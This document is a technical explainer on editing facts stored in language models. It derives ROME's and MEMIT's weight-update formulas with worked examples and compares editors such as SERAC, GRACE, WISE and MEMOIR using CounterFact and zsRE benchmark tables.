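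Since $W'K - WK = \Delta K$, the quantity to minimize is

$$\|\Delta K\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}\big(\Delta C \Delta^{\top}\big), \qquad C = KK^{\top}.$$

$C$ is the second moment of the ordinary keys and records which directions they commonly point in. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 keys, collected by running Wikipedia articles through the model and recording the key at every token, not just at subject names. ROME computes this estimate once per layer and can reuse it for every edit.

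With the residual $r = v - Wk$, the constraint becomes $\Delta k = r$. A vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ brings the constraint into the objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Delta C\Delta^{\top}\big) - \Lambda^{\top}(\Delta k - r).$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $\Delta$ is zero, so

$$\Delta C = \Lambda k^{\top}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \Delta = \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top},$$

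because $C$ is symmetric. Putting this into the constraint gives $\Lambda\,(k^{\top}C^{-1}k) = r$. The quantity in brackets is a single number, so dividing by it gives $\Lambda$, and the change is

$$\Delta = \frac{r\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}.$$

The formula works only if $C$ is invertible. In GPT-2 XL each key has 6,400 entries, so the sample must contain 6,400 linearly independent keys. Gupta and colleagues note that in practice it always does. The scale of $C$ doesn't matter, because it cancels between the numerator and the denominator.

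For any other key $q$, the edit moves the output by

$$\Delta q = \frac{k^{\top}C^{-1}q}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}\; r .$$

The update therefore shifts every output along the same vector $r$, scaled by a factor that depends on the key. This factor is one for the edited key and can be close to zero for others. When another key overlaps with the edited key, its factor is not zero and the edit leaks into its output. $C^{-1}$ reduces this leak along the directions most common in ordinary text.

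A case with two dimensions shows the effect. Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad C = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad k = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad v = \begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Ordinary keys are typically twice as large in the first direction as in the second, so the first is the common direction. The matrix now returns $Wk = (1,1)$, which leaves a residual of $r = (1,-1)$. Next, $C^{-1}k = (0.25,\,1)$ and $k^{\top}C^{-1}k = 1.25$. Dividing one by the other gives the row vector $(0.2,\,0.8)$, so

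$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.2 & 0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.8\\-0.2&-0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad W' = \begin{pmatrix}1.2&0.8\\-0.2&0.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The new matrix $W'$ maps $k$ to $(2,0)$, as required. The output for the key $(1,0)$, which points in the common direction, changes by $0.2\,r$, and the output for $(0,1)$ changes by $0.8\,r$.

An editor that ignored $C$ would use the row vector $(0.5,\,0.5)$. This also satisfies $W'k = v$, but it moves both directions equally. The disturbance to ordinary keys, $\mathrm{tr}(\Delta C\Delta^{\top})$, is

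$$2\,(4\cdot 0.2^2 + 1\cdot 0.8^2) = 1.6 \quad\text{with } C, \qquad 2\,(4\cdot 0.5^2 + 1\cdot 0.5^2) = 2.5 \quad\text{without it.}$$

The factor of 2 is the squared length of $r$. Using $C$ cuts the disturbance by about a third while making the same edit.

Plain fine-tuning uses $k$ itself as the row vector, as in the example without $C$. MEND learns a better row vector, while ROME calculates one. A ROME edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds on one graphics processor. Trained editors take about a tenth of a second per edit, but they first need hours or days of training.

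The constraint holds exactly for the averaged key. In a real prompt, the key at "States" differs slightly from this average, so the matrix returns a vector close to $v$, and the model may not give the new answer.

### Results on CounterFact and zsRE

Meng and colleagues made single edits for 7,500 CounterFact records on GPT-2 XL and 2,000 on GPT-J. They used the lenient CounterFact scoring. For locality, they counted the neighbor prompts on which the old object stayed more probable than the new one. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three scores, so one low value lowers it sharply.

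| Model | Editor | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% | 30.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning, one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% | 65.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% | 66.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | Knowledge Neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% | 35.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | KnowledgeEditor | 84.3% | 75.4% | 30.9% | 52.2 |
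| GPT-2 XL | MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% | 57.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEND, trained on CounterFact | 100.0% | 97.0% | 5.5% | 14.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% | 89.2 |
| GPT-J | None | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% | 23.6 |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning, one layer | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% | 25.5 |
| GPT-J | Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% | 68.7 |
| GPT-J | MEND | 97.4% | 53.6% | 53.9% | 63.2 |
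| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% | 91.5 |

Knowledge Neurons, another method from 2022, uses gradients to pick out individual neurons associated with a fact and rewrites their weights.

Most of the editors could insert the new fact, but only ROME did well at both extending it to rewordings and keeping it from spreading to neighboring subjects. Plain fine-tuning extended the fact to rewordings but also to neighboring subjects. Constrained fine-tuning left most neighboring subjects unchanged but failed on about half of the rewordings. Training MEND on CounterFact raised its generalization to 97.0%, but the edited model then gave the new object a higher probability than the correct one for nearly every neighboring subject.

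The scores count only which of two objects is more probable, not by how much. After ROME's edits, the new object was more probable than the old one by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the edit prompts, but by only 62.7 points on reworded prompts. The new answer was therefore often much less certain on reworded prompts than the 96.4% score suggests.

ROME's advantage was smaller on zsRE, where the new answer had to be the model's top choice. On 10,000 records, Meng and colleagues report these results for GPT-2 XL:

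| Editor | Reliability | Generalization | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 21.3% | 24.2% |
| Fine-tuning, one layer | 99.6% | 82.1% | 23.2% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 92.3% | 47.2% | 23.4% |
| KnowledgeEditor | 65.5% | 61.4% | 24.9% |
| KnowledgeEditor, trained on zsRE | 92.4% | 90.0% | 23.8% |
| MEND | 75.9% | 65.3% | 24.1% |
| MEND, trained on zsRE | 99.4% | 99.3% | 24.1% |
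| ROME | 99.8% | 88.1% | 24.2% |

MEND generalized better than ROME after training on similar questions, but did much worse without that training. ROME used no zsRE examples for training. The editors' scores in the last column are nearly the same.

Fifteen volunteers compared passages that GPT-2 XL wrote freely after 50 different facts were edited with either ROME or constrained fine-tuning. They chose ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact 1.8 times as often as the fine-tuned model's text, but they rated ROME's text as somewhat less fluent.

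Meng and colleagues also compared ROME with an editor that fine-tuned attention weights in an upper layer. After an edit placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome, both models completed the edit prompt correctly. But when asked "What is the Eiffel Tower?", the model with edited attention generated an answer describing it as a symbol of France, while the ROME model's answer described it as the symbol of Rome. This fits the idea that the MLP edit changes what the model retrieves about the subject, not just its response to one wording.

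ROME also works on a later model, Llama-2-7B, in a corrected version called R-ROME. The correction avoids the model collapse that a single ROME edit can cause. Gupta and colleagues used R-ROME to edit 1,000 CounterFact facts, one at a time. Reliability was 100%, generalization 96.7% and locality 80.8%, again with the lenient scoring.

### Whether the edit depends on the tracing

Meng and colleagues used ROME partly to test their account of recall. They applied it at many combinations of token and layer in GPT-2 XL and found that it worked best at the last subject token, with generalization highest at layer 18. These results agree with the average tracing map.

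Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing results with editing success for each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They found that tracing results don't predict which layer is best to edit. After accounting for the choice of layer, tracing results explained only another 0.1% of the variance in ROME's success. The update can work without that premise because the formula needs only a key and a target value. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. ROME scored above 96% at every layer they tested except the last.

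The formula can also be applied to models other than transformers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied it to three matrices in Mamba, a language model with no attention or separate MLP layers.

### Known limits

ROME inserts one fact at a time. *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (2025) attributes this limit to the exact constraint, which also makes ROME's single edits more precise than those of its successors. MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues developed next, relaxes the constraint so that it can insert many facts together.

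ROME can be applied repeatedly, but $C$ describes only the keys of ordinary text, so a later edit doesn't specifically protect the keys of earlier ones. Two edits about the same subject conflict more directly because they share the same key. If someone edits the president of the United States and then its capital, the second edit replaces the value that the first one wrote. The first edit lasts only if the new value happens to preserve it, and no term in the loss requires this.

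An edit also changes a relation in only one direction. Changing what the model says after "The Space Needle is" doesn't change how it continues "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". The subject of the second prompt is Seattle, which has a different key, so editing the fact in the other direction takes a second edit.

Finally, ROME depends on a named subject, because it reads the key at the last token of the name. A question about "the country whose capital is Washington" doesn't mention the United States, so the edit affects the answer only if the model produces a similar key somewhere in the prompt. It is also unclear what the subject would be for knowledge that isn't about a particular thing, such as a rule of logic or arithmetic. Meng and colleagues did not test logical, spatial or numerical knowledge. They presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical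 method for large-scale updates.

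## Editing thousands of facts at once (from late 2022)

An election or a company merger can make hundreds of facts outdated at once, and ROME would have to insert the new ones one at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which computes the weight changes for all the facts together. Like ROME, it takes its keys from the last token of each subject, but it drops ROME's requirement that the matrix return every target value exactly, and it divides each edit among several layers.

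### A compromise between new and old facts

A large batch of edits can be impossible to fit exactly. Two edits may have the same key but need different values. Even without such conflicts, a layer whose keys have 6,400 entries, as in GPT-2 XL, can fit at most 6,400 arbitrary key-value pairs exactly. MEMIT therefore allows some error on the new facts and balances it against the disturbance to old ones.

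Let the columns of $K_0$ be ordinary keys, those of $K$ the keys of the edits, and those of $V$ their target values. MEMIT looks for the change $\Delta$ that minimizes

$$\|\Delta K_0\|^2 + \|(W+\Delta)K - V\|^2 .$$

The residuals form a matrix $R = V - WK$ with one column per edit, so the second term equals $\|\Delta K - R\|^2$. With $C = K_0K_0^{\top}$, the first term is $\mathrm{tr}(\Delta C\Delta^{\top})$, the same quantity that ROME minimizes. Setting the derivative with respect to $\Delta$ to zero gives

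$$\Delta C + (\Delta K - R)K^{\top} = 0, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \Delta = RK^{\top}\big(C + KK^{\top}\big)^{-1}.$$

In ROME the scale of $C$ cancels, but here it sets the weight of old knowledge. Meng and colleagues use $C = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^{\top}]$, where the average is over keys from Wikipedia text and $\lambda$ is 15,000 for GPT-J. Old knowledge then has the same weight as 15,000 ordinary keys. When they raised $\lambda$, locality improved but reliability and generalization fell. The overall score was highest with $\lambda$ near 10,000.

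In the two-dimensional example from the ROME section, $W$ is the identity, $C = \mathrm{diag}(4,1)$, $k = (1,1)$ and $r = (1,-1)$. MEMIT's formula gives

$$C + kk^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix}5&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad k^{\top}\big(C+kk^{\top}\big)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac19 & \tfrac49\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta = \begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac19 & \tfrac49\end{pmatrix}.$$

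Since $\Delta k = \tfrac59 r$, the edit writes only 5/9 of the residual. The matrix now returns about $(1.56,\,0.44)$ for $k$ instead of the target $(2,0)$, but the disturbance to ordinary keys falls from ROME's 1.6 to about 0.49. MEMIT therefore makes 56% of the edit with 31% of the disturbance. For a single edit, MEMIT's change is always ROME's change multiplied by $s/(1+s)$, where $s = k^{\top}C^{-1}k$ (1.25 in the example). As the weight on old knowledge shrinks, this factor approaches one, so MEMIT's change approaches ROME's. The formula also has a solution for any set of edit keys, as long as $C$ is invertible.

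To test whether the compromise costs accuracy, Gupta and colleagues derived a batch version of ROME called EMMET, which keeps the exact constraints:

$$\Delta = R\,\big(K^{\top}C^{-1}K\big)^{-1}K^{\top}C^{-1}.$$

The matrix in brackets proved numerically unstable to invert, so they added $\alpha I$ to it, with $\alpha = 0.1$. EMMET and MEMIT then gave nearly the same scores in batches of up to 10,000 edits, and they damaged Llama-2-7B's performance on other language tasks to a similar degree. Gupta and colleagues suggest that exactness brings little because each key is only an average over several contexts. But there is a simpler explanation, because the stabilized formula satisfies

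$$R\,\big(K^{\top}C^{-1}K + \alpha I\big)^{-1}K^{\top}C^{-1} = RK^{\top}\big(\alpha C + KK^{\top}\big)^{-1}.$$

This is MEMIT's own formula with a tenth of the weight on old knowledge, so the experiment compared two settings of one method. It can't show how truly exact constraints would perform on a large batch. Gupta and colleagues did compare exact constraints with the compromise for single edits in a single layer. The two were almost equal on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but on Llama-2-7B the exact version scored five points higher on generalization.

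### Spreading an edit over several layers

The hidden state is a running sum, so several MLP layers can each add part of the change that an edit needs. Meng and colleagues chose the layers by using causal tracing to find the range where MLP outputs mattered most. This gave layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, and they used layers 6 to 10 in GPT-NeoX. They wanted to keep the change to each matrix small because earlier work had linked small weight changes to more robust edits.

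MEMIT sets its target at the last layer of the range, $L$. For each fact, it finds a target hidden state $z$ at the subject's last token by gradient descent, much as ROME finds its target value. The program then moves upward through the range. At layer $l$, it assigns the residual

$$r^{l} = \frac{z - h^{L}}{L-l+1},$$

where $h^L$ is the current hidden state at layer $L$, and computes the weight change with the formula above. In GPT-J, layer 3 receives a sixth of the total, layer 4 a fifth of what then remains, and layer 8 everything that is left.

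MEMIT updates layers from lowest to highest because a change in one layer alters the keys of all the layers above it. It runs the prompts again after each update, so it computes each layer's change from keys that already include the changes below. It also remeasures the remaining gap each time, so later layers can correct a shortfall. Suppose two layers each write 5/9 of the change assigned to them, as in the example, and the change passes upward unaltered. The first is assigned half the residual and writes 28% of the total. The second is assigned the remaining 72% and writes 40%, for a combined 68%, compared with 56% for a single layer.

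On GPT-J, editing more layers in the chosen range improved reliability, generalization and locality, while edits to late MLP layers or to attention worked considerably worse. However, Gupta and colleagues found that editing one layer was enough for batches of up to 4,096 facts on GPT-J, 1,024 on GPT-2 XL and 256 on Llama-2-7B. For larger batches, spreading the edit across several layers helped on GPT-J and GPT-2 XL but not on Llama-2-7B.

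### Results with 10,000 edits

Meng and colleagues inserted up to 10,000 CounterFact facts into one model, after removing requests that contradicted each other. MEMIT and MEND applied the edits together, fine-tuning trained one layer on all of them, and ROME applied them one after another. The researchers used the lenient CounterFact scoring. Fluency measures the variety of word sequences in generated text and falls when the model repeats itself.

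| Model | Editor | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Overall | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | None | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% | 22.4 | 622.4 |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning with weight decay | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% | 67.6 | 293.9 |
| GPT-J | MEND | 15.7% | 18.5% | 83.0% | 23.1 | 618.4 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% | 50.3 | 589.6 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% | 85.8 | 619.9 |
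| GPT-NeoX | None | 16.8% | 18.3% | 81.6% | 23.7 | 620.4 |
| GPT-NeoX | MEMIT | 97.2% | 82.2% | 70.8% | 82.0 | 606.4 |

MEND's high locality means little, since MEND barely changed the model. ROME's three scores are all close to 50%, as they would be if the model guessed randomly between two objects, so the edited model had probably lost the facts altogether. ROME had worked well for up to 10 edits and began to decline at 32. Fine-tuning inserted the facts, but the model could no longer write normal text. Only MEMIT avoided all these failures, though it lowered locality by about ten points.

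A separate test used 10,000 zsRE facts and counted an answer as correct only if it was the model's top choice. On GPT-J, MEMIT reached 96.7% reliability and 89.7% generalization. Fine-tuning reached 69.6% and 64.8%, while MEND and ROME scored below the unedited model's 26.4% and 25.8%. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 27.0% to 26.6% with MEMIT and to 0.9% with ROME.

MEMIT took 7.4 hours to make the 10,000 CounterFact edits, compared with 12.3 hours for ROME, 29 minutes for fine-tuning and 98 seconds for MEND, excluding its training time. Most of MEMIT's time went into finding the target hidden states one by one. These searches are independent, so they could run in parallel.

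Meng and colleagues also tried two practical cases on GPT-J. In one, they inserted the results of the November 2022 US elections for Congress and state governors, with 100% reliability and 94% generalization. In the other, they edited the model's knowledge of which constellations 289 stars belong to, which raised its accuracy from 53% to 86%.

Liu and colleagues found that batch editing remained effective on a later model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, after 10,000 CounterFact edits, whereas sequential editing with MEMIT failed after 2,000.

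### Dividing the residual differently

MEMIT optimizes a target for the complete hidden state, which combines the outputs of attention and MLP layers, but it changes only MLP weights. Li, Li and colleagues (2023) argued in *PMET* that this makes the MLP layers store information they don't need. Their method optimizes separate changes to the attention and MLP outputs at the last critical layer, then writes only the MLP change into the weights. They included the attention output because optimizing the MLP output alone sometimes failed to produce the new answer.

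PMET also divides the residual by $\sqrt{L-l+1}$ instead of $L-l+1$. Layer 3 of GPT-J then receives 41% of the residual rather than 17%. Li and colleagues tested the parts separately with 10,000 CounterFact edits on GPT-J:

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% | 85.8 |
| PMET | 99.5% | 92.8% | 71.4% | 86.2 |
| PMET without the attention target | 98.9% | 89.0% | 71.6% | 85.0 |
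| PMET with MEMIT's division | 96.7% | 78.4% | 77.3% | 83.3 |

When PMET divided the change among layers as MEMIT does, it scored below MEMIT overall. Its small advantage therefore depends on writing larger changes into the lower layers, and not just on its separate targets. Those larger changes also explain its lower locality.

In *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) questioned whether the lower layers should receive a share of the last layer's residual. They replaced one layer's MLP output at a time with its assigned new value and measured how much the probability of the new answer rose. Replacing the last critical layer's output raised it by nearly 1, but replacing the first's raised it by less than 0.1 in all three models tested. This isn't decisive, because MEMIT isn't designed for one layer's share to produce the answer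 alone.

In their other, more informative experiment, they computed a fresh target for each layer, updated the layers in order, and counted the optimization steps each one needed. On Llama-3-8B the first layer took 25 steps, the second 11, and the third fewer than one on average, so two layers were nearly enough. Their strategy, BLUE, updates only the first and last critical layers and computes a separate target for each.

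In a test of 2,000 CounterFact edits made in successive batches of 100, BLUE raised MEMIT's reliability on Llama-3-8B from 65.7% to 99.6% and its locality from 51.6% to 83.8%. On GPT-J, where MEMIT already reached 98.6% reliability, the main gain was in locality, from 63.6% to 74.6%. Because the batches followed one another, these figures also reflect how well the model withstands repeated editing, and they don't show how much BLUE would help with one large batch.

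### Facts with the same or similar keys

Because the key depends only on the subject, "John Smith's father is" and "John Smith's employer is" need different values for the same key. If their residuals are $r_1$ and $r_2$, MEMIT's formula gives

$$\Delta k = \frac{s}{1+2s}\,(r_1+r_2),$$

which approaches the average of the two residuals when $s$ is large. Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, measured the effect with batches of facts about one person. MEMIT's reliability dropped sharply with only two facts and fell below 50% with ten. With a different subject for each fact, it stayed close to 100% even in batches of 100.

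MEMIT-Merge searches for one value vector that makes all the new answers about a subject probable. This can work because later layers also receive the relation from the prompt, so they can draw different answers from the same vector. However, one vector can hold only a limited number of answers. Dong and colleagues report success rates above 90% at batch sizes where MEMIT had fallen to around 50%, but their results for 100 facts about John Smith are much lower. In that test, merging raised reliability from 38% to 71% and generalization from 29% to 44% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and raised reliability from 27% to 51% on GPT-J. Few users would need to change 100 facts about one person, so the smaller batches are more realistic.

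Keys that are merely similar cause a milder form of the same problem. After a batch edit, the shift at key $k_i$ is

$$\Delta k_i = \sum_j \beta_{ij}\,r_j, \qquad \beta_{ij} = k_j^{\top}\big(C+KK^{\top}\big)^{-1}k_i ,$$

so each fact receives a mixture of residuals. The mixing does little harm if facts with similar keys also have similar residuals. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *EAMET*, call a mismatch between the two embedding misalignment. They measure it for each fact by comparing its key's cosine similarities to the other keys with its residual's similarities to the other residuals.

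EAMET reduces the mismatch while it searches for the targets. It processes the facts one after another and adds two penalties to the usual loss. One is the KL divergence between the two sets of similarities, and the other is the squared difference between them for the most similar keys. The weight update is the same as in MEMIT.

The evidence that misalignment is the main cause of failure is mixed. On Llama-2-7B, MEMIT's accuracy fell from 98.5% with 200 edits to 86.8% with 1,000, while total misalignment rose from 79 to 554. Much of that rise comes from summing over more facts, since the average per fact rose only from 0.40 to 0.55. On DeepSeek-7B, the average rose more, from 0.34 to 0.56, but accuracy fell by less than two points. A comparison within one batch supports the idea better. When Dai and colleagues put five tokens of other text before the prompts on Llama-2-7B, accuracy was 94%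 for the ten least misaligned facts and 46% for the ten most misaligned.

Dai and colleagues tested EAMET with a stricter score than CounterFact's, requiring the model to produce the new answer. EAMET reached about 90% reliability with 10,000 edits across six models. Its reliability averaged 14 points higher than the other methods' on CounterFact and 8 points higher on zsRE. Its accuracy also stayed high with up to 200 tokens of text before the prompt.

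## Editors that leave the original weights unchanged (from 2022)

Writing an edit into a model's weights can disturb other facts. Memory-based editors avoid this by storing edits outside those weights. If a query doesn't concern any stored edit, the original model answers as it did before.

These editors differ in how they store edits and in the rule that matches queries to edits. The rule can make two kinds of routing error. It can fail to match a reworded query to its edit, so the model gives the old answer, or it can match a query to an edit that doesn't apply, so the edit affects an answer it shouldn't.

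### Edits stored as text

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, introduced SERAC, which stores each edit as plain text, such as "Who is the president of the United States? Donald Trump". It adds two small networks to the original model $f$. A scope classifier $g(z,x)$ estimates the probability that the query $x$ is in the scope of the stored edit $z$. A second language model $h(z,x)$ reads the edit together with the query and writes the answer. SERAC finds the edit $z^*$ with the highest probability and returns

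$$\tilde f(x) = \begin{cases} h(z^*, x) & \text{if } g(z^*, x) \ge 0.5 \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Because the second model takes the edit as input, it can answer questions whose answers the edit only implies. For example, it can answer "false" when asked whether it is true that Joe Biden is the president, even though that word doesn't appear in the edit.

The faster of two classifiers encodes the edit and the query as one vector each and computes $g = \exp(-d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between the vectors. The threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a distance of about 0.83, so every edit applies within the same radius. The slower classifier processes both texts together and can compare them word by word. Mitchell and colleagues train the classifier and the second model separately on practice edits. Neither needs the original model's weights, and the same pair worked almost equally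 well with T5 models of different sizes.

The main tests applied ten edits at once. The harder zsRE test adds implied and true-or-false questions, and its out-of-scope questions resemble the edit. Each cell gives the share of in-scope queries answered correctly, followed in brackets by the share of out-of-scope answers that changed.

| Editor | zsRE | zsRE, harder version | Fact-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
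| MEND | 82.3% (18.7%) | 47.8% (25.5%) | 59.8% (2.1%) |
| Lookup | 94.4% (5.1%) | 51.5% (13.2%) | 56.5% (1.0%) |
| Retrieve and prompt | 48.7% (3.0%) | 27.8% (2.7%) | 62.7% (1.0%) |
| SERAC | 98.6% (0.9%) | 91.3% (2.8%) | 87.7% (5.1%) |

The lookup method stores a hidden state and an answer for each edit, and returns that answer whenever a query's hidden state is close enough to the stored one. This works for reworded queries, but the method can only repeat the stored answer, so it gets true-or-false questions wrong.

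Most of SERAC's remaining errors came from the classifier. In the harder zsRE test, the classifier recognized 98.5% of the easy in-scope questions but only 85.5% of the hard ones. The second model answered 98.7% of the hard ones correctly when it had the right edit. The slower classifier helped most in fact-checking, where two claims may differ only in a number, such as 105,000 or 111,000 deaths. There, 24.7% of out-of-scope answers changed with the faster classifier, compared with 7.4% with a slower one built on the same kind of network.

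SERAC gives the same result whether edits arrive together or one after another, since it only adds them to a list. It handled 75 edits with almost no decline, while MEND failed almost completely with that many. But SERAC retrieves only one edit per query, so it can't combine two edited facts. It also needs a large set of example edits for training.

In-context editing needs no second model. IKE (In-Context Knowledge Editing), a method from 2023, puts the new fact into the original model's prompt, along with worked examples called demonstrations. Some demonstrations repeat a new fact, some apply it to a rewording, and others keep the old answer to an unrelated question. The model must infer from these examples whether the new fact matters for the query. The method works through an ordinary text interface, without access to weights or hidden states. A prompt can hold only a limited number of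 facts, so a large collection of edits still needs a retrieval step. MeLLo extends the approach to questions that depend on several facts, and SCR combines retrieval with a step that selects the relevant text.

The retrieve-and-prompt row in the table shows Mitchell and colleagues' closest test to IKE. This method uses SERAC's classifier to find the edit, but the original model generates the answer, and it often failed to use the retrieved text. The result is weak evidence against IKE because the test included no demonstrations and its question-answering model had only 770 million parameters.

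### Edits stored as vectors

*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) introduced GRACE, an editor that needs no practice edits. It learns from a stream of single corrections, each with one prompt and the right answer. GRACE attaches a list of entries, called a codebook, to one layer $l$ of the model. Each entry has a key $k_i$, a value $v_i$ and a radius $\varepsilon_i$. The key is the hidden state that entered layer $l$ when the model processed the edit prompt, and the value is a vector that can replace the layer's output. GRACE finds the value by 100 steps of gradient descent on the new answer, with the model's weights frozen.

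For a query with hidden state $h$, GRACE looks up the nearest key $k_i$ and sets the output of the layer to

$$\begin{cases} v_i & \text{if } \|h - k_i\| < \varepsilon_i \\ f^{\,l}(h) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $f^{\,l}$ is the original layer. In models that generate text, it replaces the output only at the last token of the prompt.

When a new correction arrives, GRACE measures the distance $d$ from its hidden state to the nearest key. With a starting radius $\varepsilon_0$, the algorithm has three cases:

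1. **Add.** If the codebook is empty or $d > \varepsilon_i + \varepsilon_0$, GRACE creates a new entry with radius $\varepsilon_0$.
2. **Widen.** If the prompt is closer than that and the nearest entry gives the same answer, GRACE increases that entry's radius to $\varepsilon_i + \varepsilon_0$, which is enough to cover the new prompt.
3. **Split.** If the nearest entry gives a different answer, GRACE reduces its radius to $d/2$ and adds a new entry with radius $d/2$, so the two balls only touch.

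Suppose hidden states had two entries instead of hundreds or thousands, and "The president of the United States is" had the hidden state $(0,0)$. The first edit stores this state as a key, with radius $\varepsilon_0 = 1$ and a value that produces "Donald Trump". The rewording "Who is the current president of the United States?" has the hidden state $(1.2,\,0.9)$, which is 1.5 from the key. This is outside the radius, so the model still answers "Joe Biden".

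If someone submits the rewording as a second correction, GRACE finds a nearby entry with the same answer and widens its radius to 2. The model now answers the rewording correctly, but "The president of France is", at $(0,\,-1.8)$, also falls inside the ball, so the model names Donald Trump as president of France. Correcting this error causes a split at $d = 1.8$, which leaves both entries with a radius of 0.9. The model then answers the France prompt correctly, but the rewording is outside both balls, so its answer is "Joe Biden" again. Submitting the rewording again widens the first radius to 1.9. The model still answers the France prompt correctly because that prompt's own key is nearer.

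If implemented exactly as written, the algorithm also fails when a fact changes twice. After the next election, the same prompt would need another answer. The prompt's hidden state is identical to the stored key, so $d = 0$ and the split sets both radii to zero. Neither entry can then match any query, and the model returns to its original answer.

Hartvigsen and colleagues used GRACE to make 1,000 zsRE edits to a T5 model with 60 million parameters. The F1 score, which measures word overlap with the right answer, rose from 31% to 96% on the edited questions and fell from 72% to 69% on the model's original task. An adaptation of SERAC without practice edits stayed at 31% on the edited questions. GRACE needed 137 entries for the 1,000 edits because many of them shared an answer. When it was used to replace 1,392 false sentences in biographies, nearly every edit needed its own entry.

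In a run of 3,000 edits, GRACE also handled some rewordings it hadn't seen, and a larger starting radius helped. On larger models, it mostly failed to handle unseen rewordings. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested GRACE with 1,000 zsRE edits on LLaMA-2-7B in *WISE* and measured 93% reliability and 100% locality, but only 8% generalization.

### Edits stored in extra weights

T-Patcher adds one neuron for each edit, as a new row in the first MLP matrix and a new column in the second. The neuron's activation determines how strongly it affects a query, so T-Patcher needs no separate lookup. Wan, Lao and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation*, also attach a neuron, but they generate its weights with a diffusion model.

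WISE copies the second matrix $W$ of one MLP layer and makes all its edits in the copy, $W'$, called the side memory. Its routing rule uses the difference between the two matrices. For a query with key $k$ (again the vector that enters the matrix), it computes

$$s(k) = \|(W' - W)\,k\| ,$$

which is the size of the shift that the edits would cause. If $s(k)$ is larger than the lowest score recorded for any edit so far, the query goes through $W'$, and otherwise through $W$. During editing, an extra loss term pushes the score up for edit prompts and down for unrelated ones, and keeps a margin between them. WISE therefore doesn't need a list of past edits. However, the threshold can only fall as edits arrive, which makes it easier for an unrelated query to pass. A false match does limited harm at first because $W'$ starts as a copy of $W$.

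WISE divides edits into groups and makes a copy of the side memory for each group to reduce conflicts between edits. A random mask for each group selects the weights that training may change. If each mask selects a fifth of the weights, any two masks share only about 4% of all the weights. WISE then merges the copies into one matrix with a method that resolves conflicts where the masks overlap. On LLaMA-2-7B, reliability fell from 98% after one edit to 77% after 1,000, and generalization fell from 92% to 72%, while locality stayed at 100%.

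MEMOIR (Wang, Dimitriadis et al., 2025) adds a matrix $W_m$, initially all zeros, beside $W$ and gives every edit its own mask. The mask selects entries of the key, which determines which columns of $W_m$ the edit can change. To build the mask, MEMOIR averages the keys over the prompt's tokens, takes the largest entries (4,096 of 14,336 on Llama-3-8B), and shuffles their positions with a fixed permutation. The shuffling moves edits away from the columns that most prompts use heavily. Similar prompts have their largest entries in similar positions, so they get similar masks.

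MEMOIR saves the mask of every edit. For a new query, it finds the saved mask that overlaps most with the query's own. If the overlap reaches a threshold $\tau$, the layer returns

$$W k + W_m\,(M^* \odot k),$$

where $M^*$ is the saved mask. Below the threshold, it returns $Wk$. Using the saved mask gives a rewording access to the same columns as the original edit. When Wang and colleagues removed the matching step and used each query's own mask, generalization fell from 85% to 77% and locality from 100% to 68%.

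They compared the three editors on Llama-3-8B with zsRE edits applied one at a time:

| Editor | Edits | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 1,000 | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| WISE | 1,000 | 66% | 64% | 100% |
| MEMOIR | 1,000 | 94% | 85% | 100% |
| GRACE | 15,000 | 99% | 28% | 100% |
| WISE | 15,000 | 43% | 41% | 100% |
| MEMOIR | 15,000 | 87% | 78% | 98% |

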